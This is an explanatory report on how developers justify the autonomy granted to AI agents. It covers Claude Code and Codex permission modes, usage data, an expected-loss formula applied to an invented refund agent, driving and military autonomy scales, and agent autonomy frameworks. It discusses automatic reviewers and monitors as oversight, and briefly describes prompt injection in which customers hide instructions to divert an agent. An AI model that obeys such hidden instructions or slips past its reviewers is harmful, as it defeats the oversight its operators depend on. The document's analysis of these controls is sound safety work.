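# How developers justify the autonomy levels they grant to deployed AI agents

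## What developers decide when they let an agent act without approval

An AI agent is an AI model with tools: software functions that let it run code, search files, send messages or move money. A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent's output includes commands that other software carries out. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), an analysis of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, makes the same distinction, describing users who hand over multi-step tasks and a system that opens files, executes commands and changes documents along the way. Each use of a tool is a tool call. To fix one line of a program, a coding agent may make one call to read the file, another to edit it and a third to run the tests, with the result of each call shaping the next.

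Developers decide which of an agent's tool calls run immediately and which wait for a person's approval. This decision sets the agent's autonomy level, which is how far it may act without a person's involvement. Developers who set a high level usually justify it by citing low error rates, monitoring, the ease of undoing the agent's actions, or low stakes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make without changing the model or its tools. Autonomy is separate from capability, which is what an agent can accomplish whatever its permissions. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. A better score on a capability test therefore doesn't by itself justify removing approval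 steps.

### The settings between "always ask" and "never ask"

The most cautious common setting relies on permission prompts, each a request for a person to approve one action before it runs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read files freely but prompts before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Developers and users can reduce the number of prompts in several ways.

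| Setting | What runs without a person's approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Little beyond reading | Claude Code's Manual mode |
| Allow rules | Calls that someone listed in advance | A rule for the one command that runs a project's tests |
| Sandbox | Anything inside a technical boundary on files, networks and credentials | Codex working in one folder with the network off |
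| Automatic review | Whatever a separate model approves | Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review |
| No checks | Nearly everything | Claude Code's bypass mode, Codex's full access |

Administrators can combine these settings. They can sandbox an agent that also has an automatic reviewer, and can add deny rules, which block a call outright, or ask rules, which force a prompt for approval. In Claude Code, deny rules apply even in bypass mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

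OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two controls: the sandbox mode, which limits what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. If a user sets the sandbox to read-only and the policy to "never", Codex can't make changes even though it never asks for approval. Claude Code has a similar mode for automated pipelines, which refuses every call that would otherwise trigger an approval prompt. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of autonomy unless one also knows what the agent is able to do.

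### Who sets the level

Four parties share the decision. The model developer's training influences when the model stops to ask; Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask the user questions when a task is ambiguous. The product developer, often at another firm, builds an agent around the model and writes its rules. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents checks each tool call against the deny rules, then the permission mode, then the allow rules. If none of these settles the call, it goes to a function the product developer wrote. A company's administrator can set the starting mode for every employee or remove automatic review from the menu. The user chooses among the options the others have left open, often with one keystroke. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, describes autonomy in use as "co-constructed by the model, the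 user, and the product".

The vendor's default applies unless someone chooses another setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on individual and team plans would start with automatic review instead of manual prompts. By November, Anthropic had extended that default to interactive terminal and editor sessions on nearly all accounts. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode. Because no person is there to answer prompts, the software denies calls that need approval unless the developer has supplied another way to grant it.

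Among users, habit seems to matter more than the kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 programmers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Neither explained the rest, some of which is measurement error. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that they distinguished sharply between single actions. Of those who answered the permission questions, 98.1% were more willing to approve read-only access, while 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. Users appear to consider how dangerous an action is but hardly consider the type of work, which is sensible because a testing task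 and a planning task can both include a deletion.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

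Users also approved less by hand as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching it.

These figures have limits, most of which the study lists. They come from one vendor and one product, and nearly all the work is software, where tests expose many mistakes before release. Turn length is a rough proxy, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users who took a while to change the setting. The approval curve also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. The upper end of the curve therefore includes only unusually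 heavy users, who may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

Anthropic interprets its data as evidence of a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Turn length rose smoothly across model releases, whereas it should have jumped if better models were the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This supports the claim that longer unsupervised work often succeeds, but it doesn't establish that such work is safe, because a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures were.

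Later data suggest that users grant agents much more autonomy. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Most of those rules were broad. 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. At OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Approval prompts do not guarantee scrutiny, since 64% of the programmers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review.

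### The expected loss from a grant

A single formula gives every justification its place:

expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of actions the agent takes in some period and p is the chance that any one of them is harmful, so N × p is the expected number of harmful actions. The term c is the chance that somebody or something stops or undoes a harmful action in time, so a fraction 1 − c of harmful actions cause damage. The average loss from each of these damaging actions is s.

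The following sections use an invented example in which a retailer deploys an agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a month, averaging $60 each. The agent reads orders, issues credits and refunds, and emails customers. Suppose it pays out wrongly on 1% of requests, and a bookkeeping check recovers half of those payments while the rest are lost in full. The expected loss is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $60, or $600 a month.

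For the emails, suppose, again for illustration, that one in 20,000 discloses another customer's personal data and that each leak costs $10,000 to deal with. Suppose also that sent emails can't be recalled, so c is zero. The expected loss is then 2,000 × 0.00005 × $10,000, or $1,000 a month, which is more than the loss from wrong refunds, even though sending an email moves no money. A developer who averaged p, c and s over all the agent's actions before multiplying could miss this. It is safer to apply the formula to each type of action and add up the results.

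| Argument for autonomy | Term it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely errs | p | How costly the rare error is, and whether an attacker can provoke it |
| A reviewer or monitor catches errors | c | Whether it recognizes the harmful actions, and whether anyone responds in time |
| Staff can reverse the action | s, with help from c | Whether anyone notices while reversal is still possible |
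| Little is at stake | s | Whether the agent's access extends beyond the intended task |

Reversibility involves two terms. If staff can undo an action, the loss shrinks to the cost of the repair, which lowers s. But they can only repair what they have noticed, so the argument depends partly on monitoring. Irreversible actions are rare, at 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but as with the emails, a small share of actions can cause most of the loss.

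None of the four arguments concerns N, and autonomy tends to raise it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each user instruction in Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. An error rate that looked negligible when a person approved every step applies to many more steps once the agent can act without approval.

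Programmers who use agents ask for much the same things. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, most wanted agents that complete their work reliably, which relates to p. More than half of the responses also included requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, which relates to s and c.

The formula has its own weaknesses. It gives an average, which doesn't show whether losses arrive one at a time or all together. If the illustrative refund agent has a fault that affects every request, the retailer could pay out a large part of the month's $120,000 before anyone checks. The value of p also isn't a fixed property of the agent, because it depends on the messages customers write. A customer may try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to divert the agent from its task. Someone who finds wording that works will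 use it again, and the error rate measured on honest customers will then not predict how often the agent fails.

### What approval costs

A low expected loss is only half of a justification. The other half is what the developer gains by not asking.

Interruptions are the most visible drawback of requiring approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval to go outside the sandbox, and in manual mode each would have prompted a person. With an automatic reviewer instead, three actions ended in a question to the user. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that manual approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Long tasks are delayed most, because an agent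 that stops for permission at midnight has to wait until morning to continue.

There is less evidence about output. Anthropic reports that on its team and enterprise plans, users of automatic review submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes sent for review). The people who turned the feature on may already have been more productive, and the count measures only volume, so the figure is better treated as an upper guess at the effect of removing prompts. Supervision also remains tiring with today's tools. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of the programmers found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

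Approval prompts can also backfire. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes both the approval step and the sandbox. Users who keep the prompts may approve them out of habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 93% of prompts, though most requests are presumably harmless. A sandbox avoids repeated approvals but must be configured for each new capability. Developers should therefore judge a strict setting by how people will actually behave under it. If they assume an attentive approver, their value of c may be unrealistic.

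Dropping approval saves money when approval costs more than the additional loss it prevents, which is N × p × s times the difference approval makes to c. In the illustrative refund case, suppose a clerk spends two minutes on each request at $30 an hour, or $2,000 a month, and this check raises c for wrong refunds from 50% to 80%. The expected loss falls from $600 to $240, so the retailer would be paying $2,000 to save $360. The check would save money only if the agent erred on more than about 5.6% of refunds.

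If staff handled all 2,000 requests themselves at ten minutes each, the work would cost $10,000 a month, and they would also make mistakes. Deploying the agent would save $8,000 of that even with a clerk approving every refund, so removing the clerk would save only the other $2,000.

The result is different for the emails. Having someone read each draft for a minute would cost $1,000 a month, which equals the expected loss from leaks. On these invented figures, a human check breaks even only if the reader catches every leak, so the retailer might reasonably drop it. But a leak also harms the customers whose data it exposes, and they receive none of the saved wages. If the $10,000 covers only the retailer's own costs, s is too low and the case for dropping the check is weaker than it looks.

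## How driving and the military define levels of autonomy

Engineers were grading how much a machine may do without a person long before AI agents existed. Carmakers, armed forces and researchers who study how people work with machines all needed a short way to say who does which part of a job. The retailer in the hypothetical refund example has the same need, because if it drops the human check on emails but keeps one on refunds, its staff have to know which mistakes they are still responsible for catching.

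### The six levels of driving automation

The best-known scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could. The levels describe how the driver and the vehicle divide the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task doesn't include deciding where and when to travel, so a car can be Level 5 even if a passenger picks every destination.

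Four questions separate the levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over on failure? | Under what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
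| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Any that a human driver could manage |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. A domain can specify types of road, speeds, weather and daylight. A buyer learns little from a level without knowing the domain, because a shuttle that circles a closed campus at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be Level 4. The illustrative refund agent could have a domain too, such as domestic orders under $100 from customers who write in English.

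Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels also apply to features, not whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. One car can offer Level 1 cruise control on country roads and a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, and its owner's duties depend on which is running.

### Why Level 3 is the difficult step

At Level 2 the driver must keep watching. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic jam assistant that steers and keeps its distance from other vehicles on a freeway while the driver monitors the surroundings, ready to take control with or without warning. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must respond when the system prompts them to intervene.

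That arrangement exists because driving and coping with a breakdown are separate skills. According to an earlier edition of SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a system that can do all the driving within its domain may still be unable to handle every failure or every exit from that domain. The person is there to handle the cases the system cannot.

A real example is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in December 2021 for heavy motorway traffic, at first at up to 60 km/h. While it is on, the driver may read or watch a film. If the traffic clears, the weather worsens or a part fails, the car signals the driver, with increasing urgency, to take over within ten seconds. At 60 km/h, it travels about 170 meters in that time. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on and places an emergency call.

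Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control from an automated car, but perhaps not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing was wrong. The median time for drivers who had been reading was about six seconds, and the slowest took about 21. They were under no time pressure and might have responded faster to a real alarm. But a driver who has taken back control may still not know what the car in the next lane is doing.

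The system has to recognize trouble early enough to give the warning. Some hazards leave less than ten seconds to react, and the car must handle those itself. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is blurred in the 2021 edition. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, one of the edition's clarifications is that a Level 3 system may perform some of the fallback, and another is that a Level 4 system may send its passengers some alerts.

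An AI agent that works alone until it decides to ask a question is in much the same position. It can usually stop and wait overnight without hurting anyone, whereas a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. But it has no advantage over a car in knowing when to ask. An agent that doesn't recognise a problem it can't handle will carry on without contacting the person who agreed to be on call.

### A level assigns duties

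SAE International's summary *Automated driving* describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". Each level specifies the minimum a system does, and the levels imply no order in which products should reach the market. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on measurements of the car. A prototype that crashes often is therefore still Level 4 if its makers intended it to drive and handle failures without a person.

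In the expected-loss formula, p is the chance of a harmful action and c is the chance of stopping or undoing it. An autonomy level specifies who is supposed to stop or undo harmful actions, but it gives no value for p or c. Manufacturers look for evidence about p in road-testing mileage, and regulators decide separately, through permits and safety cases, whether a driverless car may operate. Likewise, a developer who describes an agent as "Level 4" has told customers that they needn't watch it, but the label isn't evidence that they can safely stop.

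### Older scales from human-factors research

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, MIT researchers Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale describing how a person and a computer share a decision. Later authors have reworded it slightly, and its usual form is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
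| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A permission prompt is Level 5, where the action waits until a person approves it. At Level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, so it will proceed if the approver is away at lunch. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterward, which affects whether anyone can reverse a mistake in time.

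The scale's weakness is that it uses one number for several kinds of work. To address this, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and graded the automation of each separately in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

Suppose the refund agent looks up orders and works out what each customer is owed without any help. For refunds above $200, it recommends an amount, and the software pays once a clerk agrees. Automation is high for gathering information, analysis and action, and moderate for the decision. A single overall grade wouldn't show that the clerk controls the step that commits the money. It also wouldn't show that, if the agent looked up the wrong order, the clerk would be judging a recommendation that seems sensible but is based on bad information.

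Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a way to choose the level of automation. A designer first asks how a given level would affect people's workload and grasp of the situation, and whether it would lead them to trust the machine too readily or lose their own skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of errors would be. Risk is defined as the probability of an error times the seriousness of its consequences, which is p × s in the formula used here. The first step also covers an effect the formula leaves implicit, which is that a higher level can lower c by making the remaining supervisor less able to supervise.

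### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US military's rules depend mainly on one function, the choice of target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes two main categories:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- **Autonomous weapons** can select and engage targets without further human input once someone has activated them. Some of these are **operator-supervised**, meaning that an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

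In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide a missile to impact. The operator may also select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" doesn't qualify, because the weapon would then be selecting the targets. In the terms of Parasuraman and his co-authors, the directive allows high automation of three functions but not of the fourth, decision selection.

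Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the glossary doesn't define. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording was unchanged from the earlier directive and had been central to the American position in UN talks. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, listed it among the ambiguities that the revision should have resolved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and human judgment needn't mean manual control. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both ship defenses and drones, but it means that nobody can tell from the text alone whether a given weapon complies, so compliance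 depends mostly on the reviews.

#### Reviews and testing

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice unless an exemption applies. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins and again before the military puts it into use, with a different under secretary joining the second review. In the first review they check, among other things, that the design:

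- leaves room for human judgment;
- accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets; and
- keeps each engagement within the time and area that commanders intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must break off or ask the operator for more input.

The second review requires demonstrations instead of plans. Officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, that a monitoring system will detect changes in how and where troops use it, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

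Approval lapses when the weapon changes substantially. New algorithms, missions, environments, targets or enemy countermeasures can each trigger a new review. Developers of AI agents could use a similar rule, because replacing the underlying model or connecting a new tool can invalidate the evidence that justified the agent's original autonomy level.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves officials to set the thresholds. But it defines failure broadly, including human error, jamming, decoys and hacking as well as software faults. A developer who blamed prompt injection on the attacker and left it out of an agent's error rate would be using a narrower definition than the Pentagon's.

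#### Exemptions

Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review. So do three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction; and
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

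The first exemption resembles the argument that human approval takes too long. A person can't approve each shot in time when many missiles arrive at once. The targets are also objects rather than people, and the exempted weapons still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed vehicles. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's network would therefore need no approval under the directive, no matter how freely it chose its targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

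Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the 2023 revision, reported that an official had confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. After the revision, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The public record doesn't show whether the process went unused for a decade because it deterred risky proposals or because the exemptions covered everything that anyone wanted to build.

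### The 2026 rewrite and the international talks

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and requires a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The update was due on September 3, but it isn't clear that the Pentagon met the deadline, so the description above follows the 2023 text.

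Critics objected to the pace. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately provoke such accidents in hastily fielded systems. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions, when people still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

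Congress may make part of the policy law, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the committee stage. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the proposed provisions would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. They, too, lack a detailed definition of "human judgment".

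International rules are further off. Governments have held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an international instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. The United States has favored nonbinding commitments, and Russia has opposed a new treaty.

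### The case against levels

Some of the Pentagon's own advisers thought levels were a mistake. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed the military's many studies of autonomy levels and concluded that the studies did little to help designers. The board still supported autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) quotes the board's advice to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", by which it meant automating particular functions within programmed limits.

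The board objected mainly that levels draw attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a machine has a single level of autonomy for an entire mission. A drone might fly its route automatically while an operator chooses everything it photographs, and it might take over more tasks if the radio link drops. War on the Rocks adds that different authors' levels rarely agree, so "Level 4" means little unless the reader knows whose scale it comes from.

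Instead of levels, the board proposed a three-part framework, which Bornstein (2015) later presented to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. Designers would ask which decisions belong to which role, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander. They would also ask how the division of work changes during the mission, and what they gain and lose by giving each task to the machine. These questions are more useful than levels for someone designing a system, but answering them takes a long document instead of a single word.

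J3016 meets some of the board's objections. Because its levels attach to a feature within a domain, a car can change level several times on one trip. The levels also describe a division of labor, since they specify what the person must do. Short labels are useful to people outside the design team as well. A driver needs to know in a second whether to watch the road, and an insurer or a court needs to know who was supposed to be watching. For these purposes, a crude shared scale is better than a subtle one that each team writes for itself. Developers of agents can reasonably use the board's questions in design and then publish a level, provided they state the actions and conditions it covers.

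### Anthropic's refusal over fully autonomous weapons

Contract disputes can also concern the level of autonomy. According to the Arms Control Association, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on January 9, 2026, that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose models the department already used widely, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

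Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (The administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.) He rejected mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. He accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. In the formula's terms, p is too high and c too low for a very large s. He offered joint research to improve reliability, but said the department had not accepted.

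The statement gives no error rates, so a reader can't check how far short the models fell. The argument concerns the systems of early 2026 and may not hold for better ones. Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons, those that take people "out of the loop entirely", is also narrower than the directive's autonomous category, which includes weapons whose operators can intervene. A supervised ship-defense gun is therefore autonomous under 3000.09 but arguably falls outside Anthropic's exception.

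The Pentagon's reply was mainly about who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its side of the dispute, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). An official had already complained that negotiating individual uses was impractical, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The June memorandum went further, telling agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets this as preventing a supplier from withdrawing a model even over safety concerns.

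The complaints about control and practicality do not address the claim about reliability. A better reply for the department is that its own directive requires test evidence before anyone fields an autonomous weapon, so an unreliable model should fail the review without the supplier's intervention. A supplier also sees only its own component and may not know what other safeguards the weapon has. But this reply depends on a review that officials can waive or conduct in secret, and that they were about to rewrite. A company that doubts its product has reason to want a second barrier, but the military must plan operations and so has reason to object to a company controlling that barrier.

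### What each scale measures and demands

A label on any of these scales is only as informative as the process used to assign it. Of these scales, only the directive makes a higher level harder to obtain.

| Scale | What it measures | Who assigns the level | Evidence the level itself demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Who drives, who watches, who handles failures, and under what conditions | The manufacturer, by design intent | None |
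| Sheridan and Verplank | How a person and a computer share a decision, and what the person finds out | Whoever designs or studies the system | None |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | The degree of automation in each of four functions | The designer | None for the label; the method for choosing it considers human performance, reliability and the cost of errors |
| Directive 3000.09 | Who selects targets, and whether an operator can intervene | The military organization proposing the weapon, with senior officials deciding on approval | Testing and legal review for all weapons; two senior reviews for autonomous ones, unless exempt or waived |

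## How frameworks for AI agents define levels of autonomy

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several autonomy scales for AI agents in general, but a higher level means different things on different scales. An agent's level rises on one scale when its user does less, on another when the agent can do more tasks alone, and on a third when an organization accepts responsibility for more of what the agent does. A developer who describes an agent as "Level 4" therefore has to specify which scale they are using.

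### Five levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role while the agent works: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI, with the same model, tools and computer at every level.

The table below does the same for the illustrative refund agent. In every row, the agent runs the same model, reads the same orders, and has tools to issue credits, issue refunds, and email customers.

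| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the clerk does | Control the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Looks up an order or drafts an email when asked | Works through the requests and decides each refund | The clerk starts or approves every action |
| 2: Collaborator | Takes the late deliveries and shows its progress | Takes the damage disputes, and edits or takes over the agent's cases | Handover in both directions |
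| 3: Consultant | Handles all the requests, and asks how generous to be when a photo of the damage is unclear | Answers questions and asks for changes, but can't take over a case | A way to give detailed feedback |
| 4: Approver | Decides and pays, stopping only when it is stuck or a refund exceeds $200 | Approves or rejects | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5: Observer | Settles every request | Reads the log | An emergency off switch |

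The agent would score the same on a capability test in all five rows. The rows differ in what the retailer builds around the agent and how much staff time it pays for, which is why the paper calls autonomy a design decision.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. A Level 3 research agent asks what the user wants from the final report, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Confirming is quicker, but the user considers only the agent's choice.

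Two Level 4 agents can also differ greatly, depending on what triggers a request for approval. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 monthly refund requests exceed $200, and these average $400. At two minutes each, a clerk earning $30 an hour can check them for $100. If the agent errs on 1% of them and checking raises the share of errors caught or recovered from 50% to 80%, the checks save $120. Checking all 2,000 requests would cost $2,000 and save $360. A retailer that set the threshold at $5,000 would still have a Level 4 agent, though the agent might never ask the clerk for approval.

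The scale doesn't measure how much damage an agent can do. An agent that hands out $5 store credits and one that can empty a retailer's bank account are both Level 5 if people can intervene only by switching them off. The paper treats an agent's range of tools as a separate property, called agency.

They define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so an "approver" isn't necessarily a person. For the refund agent, the initial request comes from the customer, who shouldn't approve their own refund. The table is based on the assumption that the clerk's involvement determines the agent's level of autonomy, and a developer of any customer-facing agent would have to state a similar assumption.

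### Scales built on other principles

#### Adapting the driving levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six levels of driving automation to AI agents. At A.0, an agent acts only as directed by its principal, which is a person or sometimes another system. At A.2, the principal must stay ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4, it needs no help in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it performs every task without oversight.

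An agent rates higher on the autonomy scale the more it can do without its principal. The scale doesn't measure consequences, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score those separately as "efficacy", which combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. They also score the complexity of an agent's goals and the range of work it can do, which they call "generality". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both rate A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 for efficacy and Claude scores 3, because AlphaGo can affect only the game.

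The efficacy score works less well for agents that handle money or data. It distinguishes simulated settings, "mediated" settings where a person turns the system's output into real effects, and physical settings where the system handles tangible objects. An agent that issues refunds pays customers directly but handles no physical objects, so it fits none of the three.

The autonomy levels describe what a system "can" do, which could mean either what it is able to do or what it is allowed to do. If the refund agent could settle every request but the retailer requires it to ask about large ones, it might be A.4 by ability and A.3 by permission.

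#### Levels that capability unlocks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems' progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance and generality, and adds a separate scale with six levels of autonomy: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. These names describe the AI's role, while Feng's describe the user's, so "consultant" ranks below "collaborator" here but above it on Feng's scale. An AI consultant helps only when a person asks, so it has less autonomy than an agent that decides when to consult a person.

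An agent's autonomy level rises as it takes over more of the initiative. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels, but designers may choose a lower one, or different levels for the same system in different circumstances. Each "unlocking" is a prediction of when that level is likely to work. The 2023 paper listed fully autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and predicted that they would need an AI that matched at least the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Programmers have since switched off approvals in coding agents without first establishing that the AI met this standard.

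Morris and colleagues also differ from Feng in assuming that a Level 5 agent acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. Feng's Level 5 agent has no means of consulting its user. A developer justifying Level 5 autonomy on Morris's scale can't rely on that assumption, because good behavior without oversight is what the developer needs to prove. Morris's scale also gives little help with single actions, such as whether a retailer's agent may send an email, because the risks it lists are broad ones like over-trust and mass job losses.

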